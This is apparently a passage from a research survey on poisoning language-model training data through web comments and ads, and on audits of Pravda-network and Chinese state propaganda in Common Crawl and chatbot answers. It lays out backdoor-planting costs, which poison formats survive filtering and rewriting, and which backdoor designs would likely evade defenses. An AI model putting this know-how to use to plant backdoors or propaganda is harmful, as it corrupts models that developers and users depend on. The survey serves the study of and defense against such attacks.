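In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To get that many into the training set, an attacker would have to try 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this within reach of automated commenting software. About 97% of those pages have no comments, and software can skip them, so the attacker would have to post only some 6,300 comments.

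Other parts of the calculation favour the attacker. HALFLIFE counts every page with comments as open to the attacker, but many sites require an account. In a larger count from the same crawl, 84,429 of 372,883 comment pages (23%) allowed posting without an account. If only those pages are usable and they pass the later stages at the same rate, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03% and the number of pages the attacker must try rises to about 820,000.

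Even that result assumes that every open comment form publishes what it receives. To avoid harming real websites and their readers, the researchers tested this only on their own machines. They installed WordPress, the software on 85% of the comment pages, with default settings that allow anonymous comments, and all their automated posts went through. Public sites often add spam filters or hold comments for a moderator, and Graf and colleagues did not measure how many planted comments these would stop. The simulation also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already saved. A real comment would have to stay up until the crawler next visited, and the crawler might not return.

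The number 250 is also hard to borrow because the simulated comments are much shorter than Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50. So 250 comments contain around 12,500 tokens, a thirty-fourth of the text in that experiment. Matching the full amount would take about 8,400 surviving comments and more than six million pages. The backdoor documents also contained nonsense after a trigger, whereas the simulated comments were fluent English. The simulation shows that thousands of planted comments could plausibly reach a training set, but not that 190,000 attempts would produce a working backdoor.

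Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to comment on every suitable page in the archive to poison that much. The two percentages are also not directly comparable, because the first is a share of crawled pages before filtering and the second is a share of documents in the dataset. The comparison is mainly useful for showing developers where to look, since guarding Wikipedia alone would protect very little of the training data.

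### Why advertisements fail and some rewritten poison survives

Graf and colleagues tested automated advertising as a second route, since advertisers also place text on other people's pages, often without the site owner seeing it first. It failed at the extraction stage because Common Crawl does not run the scripts that fill a page's empty advertising slots by auction when a reader arrives. Of more than a million advertising slots in its saved pages, 93% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement.

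A crawler that runs scripts did no better. On 10,000 pages loaded this way, about three-quarters of the ad slots filled with frames, which are separate pages from another server that the browser keeps apart from the host page's text. A further 5.6% contained readable text, but the researchers found that all of it was Google's suggested topics or stray code, not text written by advertisers. They left out sponsored articles, which publishers approve and print as ordinary text, so these results do not rule out paying to place text that way.

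Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training, which may remove poison. Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed every filter, planted four kinds of poison in them, and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Share of pages that kept it |
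|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| A trigger that makes a model repeat its instructions | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same harmful answer | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one product is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

The rewriting model's task was to keep the meaning and improve the wording. It removed random characters and odd trigger strings because they have no meaning, but about two-thirds of the planted claims, which were false but written in good English, survived. Rewriting therefore protects well against crude backdoors but poorly against propaganda. It could even help propagandists slightly, since it puts a claim from a reader's comment into the style of an encyclopedia.

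### Other pipelines and one real page

All of these survival rates come from one openly published pipeline. Commercial developers crawl and filter in their own ways, and even open pipelines vary widely. When Zhang and colleagues ran a sample of raw Common Crawl pages through three other pipelines, FineWeb's kept 8.7%, that of C4, an older public dataset, kept 15.3%, and that of DCLM, a dataset with a very selective quality classifier, kept 0.2%. If pages with planted comments passed at those rates and the earlier stages stayed the same, the inclusion probability would be between about 0.005% and 0.37%. This range is rough because each pipeline also has its own text extractor, and some may drop comments more often than others. Still, it suggests that 0.13% could be wrong by a factor of ten or more for a given developer.

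Zhang and colleagues also provide the closest thing to a live test, because the activists they studied had put their tools on the public web. Reddit users had named eight public addresses as serving machine-generated text to crawlers. Common Crawl saved such text from three of them, a total of 564 distinct documents in the first half of 2026. It missed the other five for ordinary reasons, such as a site blocking AI crawlers or building its pages with scripts that Common Crawl does not run. Planted text can therefore fail to reach the archive even when its publisher controls the whole site.

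The single Nepenthes page in FineWeb provides a check on the simulations. Common Crawl had saved 34 pages from that maze in the relevant crawl. In Zhang and colleagues' reconstruction of the FineWeb pipeline, 3.0% of such pages survived, which predicts about one survivor, and they found one. This match is weak evidence because it rests on a single page, and that was a whole page on the tool developer's own site, where no moderator could remove it. Still, it is the only case in which anyone has compared a simulated survival rate with a released training set.

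### What planted comments did to trained models

Graf and colleagues then trained models to test whether comments that reached the training set would affect them. The poison favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that praised the favoured company, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They tested each model by recording which of two answers, identical except for swapped names, it rated as more probable. Models trained on clean data rated the answer praising the favoured company as more probable slightly more than half the time.

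Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the larger ones also trained on more text. The table shows how much the poison changed the score when it made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after | Share of shift kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
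| 260 million | 10.4 billion | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before instruction tuning, the poison had much the same effect at every model size. After tuning, the largest model kept a shift of 2.6 points, which would be hard to notice in use. With a hundredth of the poison, its shift was 11.2 points before tuning and 2.3 after, so the reduction made little difference to the final result.

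The effect also depended on how the comments were formatted. The results in the table come from poison laid out like a chatbot transcript, which a filter could easily catch. When the researchers removed the question and answer labels to make the text look more like a real comment, the largest model shifted by 18.2 points before tuning and not at all afterwards.

These doses are also far larger than a commenter could easily supply. In the largest run, 0.1% of the tokens is 52 million, or about a million comments of the length used in the simulation. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, a commenter would have to try more than 700 million pages. The lowest dose, 0.001%, corresponds to about 10,000 surviving comments and nearly eight million pages, which is demanding but more plausible for a state or a large spam operation.

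### Whether larger models keep more of the poison

Hu and colleagues found the opposite size trend in their agent experiments. After post-training, the backdoor worked on 13% of prompts for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. Commercial models are far larger than any in either study, so it matters a good deal which trend applies to them.

The amount of poison does not explain the difference. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens with the same dose of poison. In the comment experiments, the largest model received twenty times as much poison as the smallest, which should have helped it keep more, yet it kept less. The amount of post-training does not explain the difference either. Hu and colleagues trained their models for five passes over about 144,000 examples, followed by two further stages, while the comment models had only two passes over chat and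 safety examples.

Poison design explains some of the gap in strength. Hu and colleagues compared mock conversations, in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the attacker's command, with ordinary documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that state the rule as a fact. The documents worked far better. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns a stated rule as knowledge it can use in many settings, while clean conversations in post-training easily overwrite an imitated response. Graf and colleagues' poison was closer to the mock conversations, which may be one reason it faded. But this does not explain the opposite trends, because with the ordinary-text trigger, even the mock conversations worked slightly better as models grew, rising from 0% to 3.2%.

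The model sizes in the two studies also overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. In the comment experiments, the whole decline had happened by 709 million parameters, near the bottom of that range, and the shift after tuning rose a little from there to the largest model. In the agent experiments, only the 4-billion-parameter model, above that range, clearly differed from the others. The results may therefore conflict less than they seem to. Part of the apparent effect of size in the agent experiments could also come from the amount of training data relative to model size. Every model trained on the same text, so the smallest had about 170 training tokens per parameter and the largest only 25.

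The most convincing explanation is still that ordinary tuning examples counteract a planted preference but do not train the model against a backdoor. Larger models probably learn more from the same examples, so they would also lose more of the preference. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier study that fits this explanation. Larger models in that study were also more likely to keep their backdoors, although the backdoors were not planted during pretraining.

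If this is right, a propagandist who relies on web comments should expect weaker results as models grow, while someone planting a backdoor might expect stronger ones. Rewriting web text works better against backdoors than against propaganda, because it removes odd trigger strings but keeps claims. A developer who both rewrites web text and tunes a large model would have some protection against each. The attack most likely to get past both defenses is a backdoor with an ordinary-text trigger, described in plain prose that a rewriting model is unlikely to change. Hu and colleagues tested such documents without a rewriting step, and Graf and colleagues' rewriting tests did not include them.

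## Audits of web archives and model memory for state propaganda

Governments already publish propaganda online in bulk, so researchers can check how much of it has reached public archives and whether existing models can reproduce it. They have focused mostly on the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages.

### What the Pravda network publishes

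VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. It attributed the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned the company and its founder in 2025, according to *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

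The sites only republish material from other sources. Their software copies posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels and articles from state outlets such as RT and TASS, translates them automatically and publishes them under new web addresses. Outlets that the EU has banned can reach European readers this way.

The usual estimate of the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The Project, a US group that studies disinformation, counted the articles that ten of the network's 97 sites published over 48 hours and scaled up the average. The estimate is rough, since one Serbian-language site published more than half of the 2,134 articles in the sample. The Project considers it too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including the one aimed at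 the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. Later writers have treated the estimate as a count. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, gives it as the number of articles published "in 2024 alone", although the Project took its sample in January and February 2025.

Hardly anyone seems to read the sites. In December 2024, the one aimed at the United States had 955 visits, which lasted 29 seconds on average. Half of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites' home pages had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, scrolling often failed, and automatic translation left errors such as "BRIKS" for BRICS, the group of emerging economies.

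### Why researchers suspect an audience of machines

The American Sunlight Project inferred from this mismatch between output and readership that the network was probably publishing for crawlers. It called the practice LLM grooming, which means publishing material online so that language models will absorb or cite it. The Project also noted that the sites used search engine optimisation and launched in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release.

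This evidence is all circumstantial. Operators optimised sites for search engines long before chatbots existed, and the wider network has spread pro-Kremlin content since 2014, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). The Project itself offered two other motives that could coexist with grooming. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people and news sites come across their claims, or to make the claims more believable by repeating them across apparently separate sources. Evading sanctions is another plausible aim. A contractor paid by volume might also produce millions of unread pages without planning to influence chatbots.

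The Project wrote that the network "may" have been built to flood language models. A year later, DFRLab called this purpose almost certain but added little direct evidence of the operators' intent.

There is stronger evidence of intent for a different Russian operator, the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, British and EU sanctions. Bloomberg journalists obtained 73 leaked files from the agency. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks meant to shape what both people and AI chatbots learn about politics. One project called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation. The agency had built at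 least three sites about Armenia, but their hosting company blocked them. The files show that a Kremlin contractor wanted to influence chatbots, but not that it succeeded or that TigerWeb had the same aim.

The practice extends beyond Russia. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) reports on an Israel-funded think tank that publishes AI-written essays for chatbots to pick up. The think tank, called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, published more than 100 unsigned reports in little more than a week, according to *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026).

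### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of Common Crawl that DFRLab published in April 2026, reports that the archive held only 37 articles from the Pravda network in November 2024 but about 40,000 English-language ones by November 2025. The network's site helped crawlers find its pages by linking in its robots.txt file to a sitemap, a list of pages that crawlers can use instead of following links to discover each one. Even so, the site was adding pages much faster than Common Crawl was saving them.

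Each monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, so all 40,000 articles would make up 0.002% of a single crawl. The real share is probably smaller, because the 40,000 appears to be a total for the whole archive. At FineWeb's survival rate of 8.7%, filtering would leave about 3,500 of the articles.

For false claims, the network's share of the pages on a subject probably matters more than its share of the whole archive. If an archive held 1,000 pages on an obscure accusation and 100 came from the network, the network would supply a tenth of the material available to train a model on it. DFRLab predicts that this concentration will "almost certainly" skew models' future answers, especially in languages with less training text, but it did not measure the network's share of the pages on any subject.

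In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset built largely from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long passages with government-scripted newspaper articles or with articles from a Chinese Communist Party study app. Only 1.64% of all documents matched, but the share ranged from about 3% to 24% among those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

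Openly state-run media also have a much larger presence than the Pravda network. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence, from the BBC to RT. These outlets supplied 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, but 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur pages. In both Belarusian and Uyghur, about 60% of the pages from these outlets came from ones under government editorial control.

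Among English state-media pages, the portion from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. State media's share of all English pages fell from 0.36% to 0.19% over the same period, so controlled outlets only grew from about 0.14% of English pages to about 0.18%. Their portion of state-media pages rose sharply after 2024 mostly because independent broadcasters blocked crawlers, which removed those broadcasters' pages while most of the controlled outlets' pages remained. The percentages also depend on how outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification to every year, which counts Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, as controlled. With the 2022 classification, the portion rose from 33% to 82%.

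### What counting by website misses

DFRLab and Li and colleagues counted pages by web address, which misses propaganda that other sites have copied. Only 12% of the matching documents that Waight and colleagues found came from known government or news sites. A blocklist of known outlets had the same weakness in *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026). Compared with human judgements of search results, it missed most of the documents that supported Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites also carried such material.

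Counting documents by web address can also overstate the amount of propaganda. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains that he associated with the Pravda network and found nearly 2 million documents from 2024 alone. But his totals may include ordinary journalism. They begin in 2013, long before TigerWeb launched the current sites, and a third of the documents were in Slovak. *Pravda* means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and a Slovak daily newspaper and an independent Ukrainian news site both have it in their names. When Brandizzi compared the text with typical propaganda phrases, he classed only about 2.68% of it as "hardcore propaganda".

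Brandizzi also searched Nemotron, a filtered training dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. He found 30 documents per million from the listed domains in its high-quality part and 2 per million in its low-quality part. He suspects that subtle propaganda gets past the filters. If his list includes real newspapers, though, a quality filter would probably favour them.

### What a model can reproduce

DFRLab also tested a trained model, because searching an archive does not show what a particular developer kept. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. A base model has not yet had post-training, which can hide what a model has memorised.

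| Material | What Common Crawl had saved | Llama's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| RT article of January 2023 on "biolabs" | At least 17 copies during 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a Doppelgänger site | Nearly 10,000 pages during 2023 | No match |
| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Pages with no article text | No match |
| Chinese state broadcaster's press release, also on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Almost word for word |

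The RT article repeated a false Kremlin claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab thinks the model memorised it because Common Crawl had saved it so often. This is plausible because models memorise repeated text more readily. FineWeb's developers, for example, remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can enter the dataset many times. Li and colleagues' collection of 118 million state-media articles would shrink to 58 million without these repeats. Publishing one article on dozens of sites in the same month may therefore add fewer copies to the dataset than keeping it online for years, although the filter would probably miss translated copies.

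Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian operation that imitates the websites of real newspapers. Thousands of its pages were archived, but the test found no sign that the model had memorised any of them. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording.

Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media through sites posing as independent news. Those sites load their articles with JavaScript, which runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl does not run JavaScript, so it saved only empty pages. It did capture one press release, which advertised a documentary about the Iraq War, because the text was in the page itself. The language model Llama could reproduce the phone numbers of companies named in other releases. The firms seem to have limited their influence on models by accident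 through their choice of web design, which they could easily change.

These tests are weaker evidence of where a model got its text. Other sites could have carried the RT article, and the broadcaster also distributed its press release through a commercial news service. A model's failure to reproduce a text is also weak evidence that the text was absent from training. Waight and colleagues gave five commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, and the models completed between 3% and 10% of them. They did no better with phrases common in ordinary Chinese web text, which they had almost certainly seen in training. This kind of test therefore misses most of the text that a model trains on.

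### Whether training data is "already compromised"

DFRLab's tests support the claim that one large model had learned the wording of at least one RT article and one Chinese press release. DFRLab concluded more broadly that training data for language models "has already been compromised". The audit cannot support this conclusion for the Pravda network, because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles and nearly a year before Common Crawl held even 38 of them. DFRLab acknowledged that, for this reason, it could not test whether the model had memorised Pravda articles.

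A model can also memorise an article without presenting its claims as true. For example, it can complete a famous speech and still describe the speech's claims as false, because its training data also includes the speaker's critics. To find out whether the RT article changed the model's answers about the laboratories, researchers would need to ask about them directly and compare the answers with those of a model trained without the article. DFRLab did not do this. It cited the 250-document experiment, but that experiment tested whether documents could plant a backdoor rather than whether they could make a model repeat a false claim.

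Waight and colleagues tested whether state text changes a model's answers. They took Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model with little Chinese training data, and continued its pretraining on articles scripted by the Chinese government. For comparison, they trained other copies on unscripted state-controlled news about similar events or on random Chinese web pages. They then gave each copy standard post-training in English. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy.

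This is good evidence that state text can change a model's opinions and that the change can last through some post-training. However, the researchers added the articles in one concentrated block at the end of training, whereas a developer's training set would mix them with other text. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but no outsider knows how closely either version of the experiment resembles commercial training.

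The commercial models tested showed a pattern that fits the experiment. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mainly there, models also tended to favour a government more in its own language where the press was less free. Other differences between languages, such as what ordinary citizens write online, could explain part of this.

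Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been mostly unintentional. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for the effect of decades of censorship and freely available state news than for LLM grooming. A covert network could influence models in the same way, but it would need to supply a large share of the text on its chosen subjects.

### Pravda links in Wikipedia

The network's claims could also enter training data through Wikipedia, a more respectable source. In March 2025, DFRLab and CheckFirst, a Finnish research company, reported 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian-language pages had 922 of the links, Ukrainian-language pages 580 and English-language pages 133. Most links led to crimea-news.com, which belongs to an early version of the network, and many were used as sources in biographies or in chronologies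 of the war.

These numbers do not measure how much propaganda the articles contained, because an editor may cite a Pravda site for an accurate date or a politician's career as well as for a false claim. DFRLab saw signs of strategy in the timing and subjects of the links, but ordinary editors could have found the sites through a search engine without knowing who ran them. The effect on training is also indirect, because a model trained on Wikipedia's text learns from the editor's sentence, not the linked page. DFRLab did not test whether any of those sentences had changed a model's answers.

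### Activists who publish corrupt data

Activists who object to AI companies copying their work say openly that they want to damage models. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). But following a group takes much less effort than running a trap for crawlers.

The group's best-known success was getting the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Such summaries rely on retrieval, so the false answer does not show that any model's weights had changed. The evidence of effects on training is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues traced only one page from activists' tools into FineWeb and found no measurable damage to a commercial model. The faulty code that Poison Fountain supplies may be more likely than nonsense to pass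 filters, because it resembles ordinary code and a quality classifier is unlikely to detect its small errors.

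## Audits of how often chatbots repeat planted claims

Finding propaganda in an archive does not show whether chatbots repeat it, so auditors ask chatbots about claims known to be false and classify the answers. Most of the chatbots they test can search the web while answering, so a false answer may come from either search results or training data. Published rates of false answers range from 5% to about 70%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how auditors design their tests.

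### NewsGuard's audit of March 2025

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Grok, on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It used three prompts for each claim. The "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, and the "leading" prompt assumed it was true and asked for more details. The "malign" prompt was meant to elicit misinformation, and sometimes included instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards.

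This gave 45 answers per chatbot and 450 in all. NewsGuard's analysts judged that 151 answers (about 33%) repeated the false claim, 82 (18%) neither repeated nor refuted it, and 217 (48%) debunked it. They counted an answer as misinformation if it stated the claim as fact or repeated it "only with a caveat urging caution".

In 56 answers (12%), the chatbot linked to a Pravda story that carried a false claim. Eight of the ten chatbots cite sources, and seven of those cited the Pravda network. NewsGuard did not name the seven because, it said, the problem affected the whole industry.

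NewsGuard also wrote that 3.6 million of the network's articles were "now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems. But that figure is the American Sunlight Project's estimate of how many articles the network publishes a year. The chatbots in the audit cited 92 different articles.

### A second audit with much lower rates

Seven weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, because search results can depend on location and chatbots vary their answers, and collected 416 answers in total.

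Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three others were about well-known claims that mainstream media had often debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five copied narrow details from Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Each prompt asked for a yes or no answer, then an explanation and a list of sources.

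Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The totals hide large differences between chatbots.

| Chatbot | Answers confirming a false claim, of 104 | Answers citing a Pravda site, of 104 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 3 | 0 |
| Copilot | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | 0 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 6 |

Gemini gave two-thirds of the false answers without ever citing the network, while Copilot often cited it but almost never confirmed its claims. On average, 17% of Gemini's answers changed between two runs of the same questions, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots, so some of its false answers may have been guesses.

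The 416 answers are effectively a smaller sample, because most are repeat answers to the same questions. Copilot cited a Pravda site in all eight of its answers to each of three questions, and in four of its eight answers to a fourth. Those four questions account for 28 of the 34 citations.

### How the two designs produce different rates

The choice of claims explains little of the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues included three easy questions, which NewsGuard may not have done. But even if all 21 false answers came from the other ten questions, the rate for those ten would be only 7%. Chatbots cited Pravda sites in 11% of answers to those ten questions, close to NewsGuard's 12%. The two audits therefore found roughly similar citation rates, and differed mainly in how often chatbots repeated the network's claims.

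The wording of the prompts probably matters more. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He had not banned it, but six of the ten chatbots answered as if he had, in many cases citing Pravda articles. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers cited a Pravda site. Unlike a question about whether an event happened, a "why" question presupposes the event and prompts the chatbot to explain it.

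The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, tested the effect of wording more directly. For *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), its analysts put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to "malicious" ones, which demanded material to support a fixed opinion. The language of the question made little difference. The results show that wording affects which sources a chatbot cites, but they don't measure how often it states something false.

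Different scoring rules widen the gap further. NewsGuard counts an answer that repeats a claim as misinformation even if it adds a warning, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Of the 30 answers in their study that cited a Pravda site without confirming its claim, ten described conflicting reports and ten called the claim unverified. Counting those 20 as misinformation would raise the study's rate from 5% to 10%. Other answers may have hedged without citing the network, so the effect of scoring could be larger.

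Timing may also have affected the results. NewsGuard's report, which debunked the claims in the five borrowed questions, was online by the time of the second audit. A chatbot that searched for those claims in April could find a reliable page that did not exist when NewsGuard ran its test.

In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, about 35% of answers from Microsoft's Copilot contained false claims, according to the technology site Dataconomy. In the April test by Alyukov and colleagues, the figure was 2%. Differences in prompt style could produce such a gap by themselves. If a chatbot never confirmed a false claim when asked a plain yes-or-no question, but went along with it half the time when the prompt was leading or malign, it would score (0 + 50 + 50) ÷ 3, or about 33%, on equal numbers of innocent, leading and malign prompts, and zero on yes-or-no questions alone. This example doesn't establish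 why Copilot's scores differed, because the two tests also used different claims and possibly different versions of the product.

Gemini gave the most false answers in the April test but ranked second best in NewsGuard's August audit, with an error rate of 16.67%, according to The Decoder. That rate matches 5 false answers out of 30, a sample so small that one answer changes a chatbot's score by more than three percentage points.

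Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, which is fair as far as the prompts go. They also criticised it for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, which applies to the malign prompts, a third of the test. Their third criticism, that NewsGuard mixed repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation, seems overstated. NewsGuard's published rules class an answer that identifies a claim as misinformation as a debunk, although they do treat hedged repetition and outright assertion alike. NewsGuard does not appear to have replied, but its July 2026 audit reported results for typical users' prompts separately from those for malign ones, which addresses part of the criticism.

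### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues think data voids, subjects on which few reliable pages exist, are the main cause of the Pravda citations. When a chatbot searches the web for a famous claim, the results include news reports and fact checks, but when it searches for an invented detail that no newspaper has mentioned, the only matching pages may be the original fabrication and copies of it.

The citations fit this explanation. All 34 came from narrow questions, and the three questions about well-known claims produced none. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found only two Pravda links in 300 answers, and its questions were mostly about widely reported subjects, such as peace talks and refugees.

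However, this pattern does not rule out manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if LLM grooming had worked, Pravda citations would appear across all kinds of questions. That might hold for grooming through training data, but material planted for retrieval would surface first where it had little competition. They acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but doubt that the Pravda network does so, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the same story. A network that copies everything would still fill many voids without choosing them, so the fact that a chatbot found a page through a data void is little evidence of why someone published it.

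A void can also exist in one language and not another. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard audit of 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods. The chatbots repeated false claims about Taiwan in 35% of answers and false claims aimed at the West in 20%. Lin and Blachez suggest that Chinese state media dominate the sources because international media cover Taiwanese news thinly. Mistral's chatbot said in Mandarin that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, citing China's state news agency, but in English it correctly found no credible evidence of this.

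The French newspaper *Les Echos* found a similar difference when it tested Mistral's chatbot on false claims about France and its president. The chatbot repeated them 58% of the time in English but 31% in French, according to Euronews (2025). French media probably cover such claims more fully, although Mistral attributed the problem to differences between assistants with and without web search.

Filling data voids with accurate pages can improve chatbots' answers, but not dependably. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that chatbots give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack also found that fact checks can greatly improve answers once they enter a model's training data. But the British fact-checking charity Full Fact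 (2026) got misinformation from several models both before and after it published fact checks on the claims.

### Newer audits and what happened to the 2025 rates

NewsGuard's repeated audits are a poor measure of trends because the claims tested change between rounds. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a false-answer rate of 20%. The rate was 35% a month later, which NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares with 18% in August 2024. Comparing July's rate with that same 18% would have shown an increase of only two percentage points.

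Part of the rise over the year was probably real. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had made chatbots decline fewer questions and given them access to the web. A chatbot that answers questions it used to decline will give more correct answers and more false ones, so its false-answer rate can rise even if it becomes more useful.

NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24% for claims from the Pravda network. This includes answers that neither repeated nor refuted the claim, so the comparable figure for March is 52%, not 33%. Either chatbots improved greatly in two months or the May claims were easier. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate of false answers on general news topics at more than 28% by January 2026.

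Lin and Blachez's July 2026 figures leave out malign prompts, so they are a better guide to what an ordinary user would see. The chatbots repeated pro-China claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. ChatGPT had the lowest rate across both languages, at 13%, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had the highest, at 40%. Some of the differences rest on very few answers. Each chatbot answered only 20 such prompts per language, so Meta AI's increase from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin came from three answers. In a separate NewsGuard test, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026).

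NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard tested the six chatbots most used in the United States. In mid-July 2026 they asked one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false claims spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. NPR passed an answer only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed one question because it presented an invented magazine report as real and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

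NPR also ran the questions through search engines, a comparison missing from most other audits. Chatbots left the false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links below them, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claims most of the time. A user who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore see less propaganda, even if the chatbot is wrong a quarter of the time.

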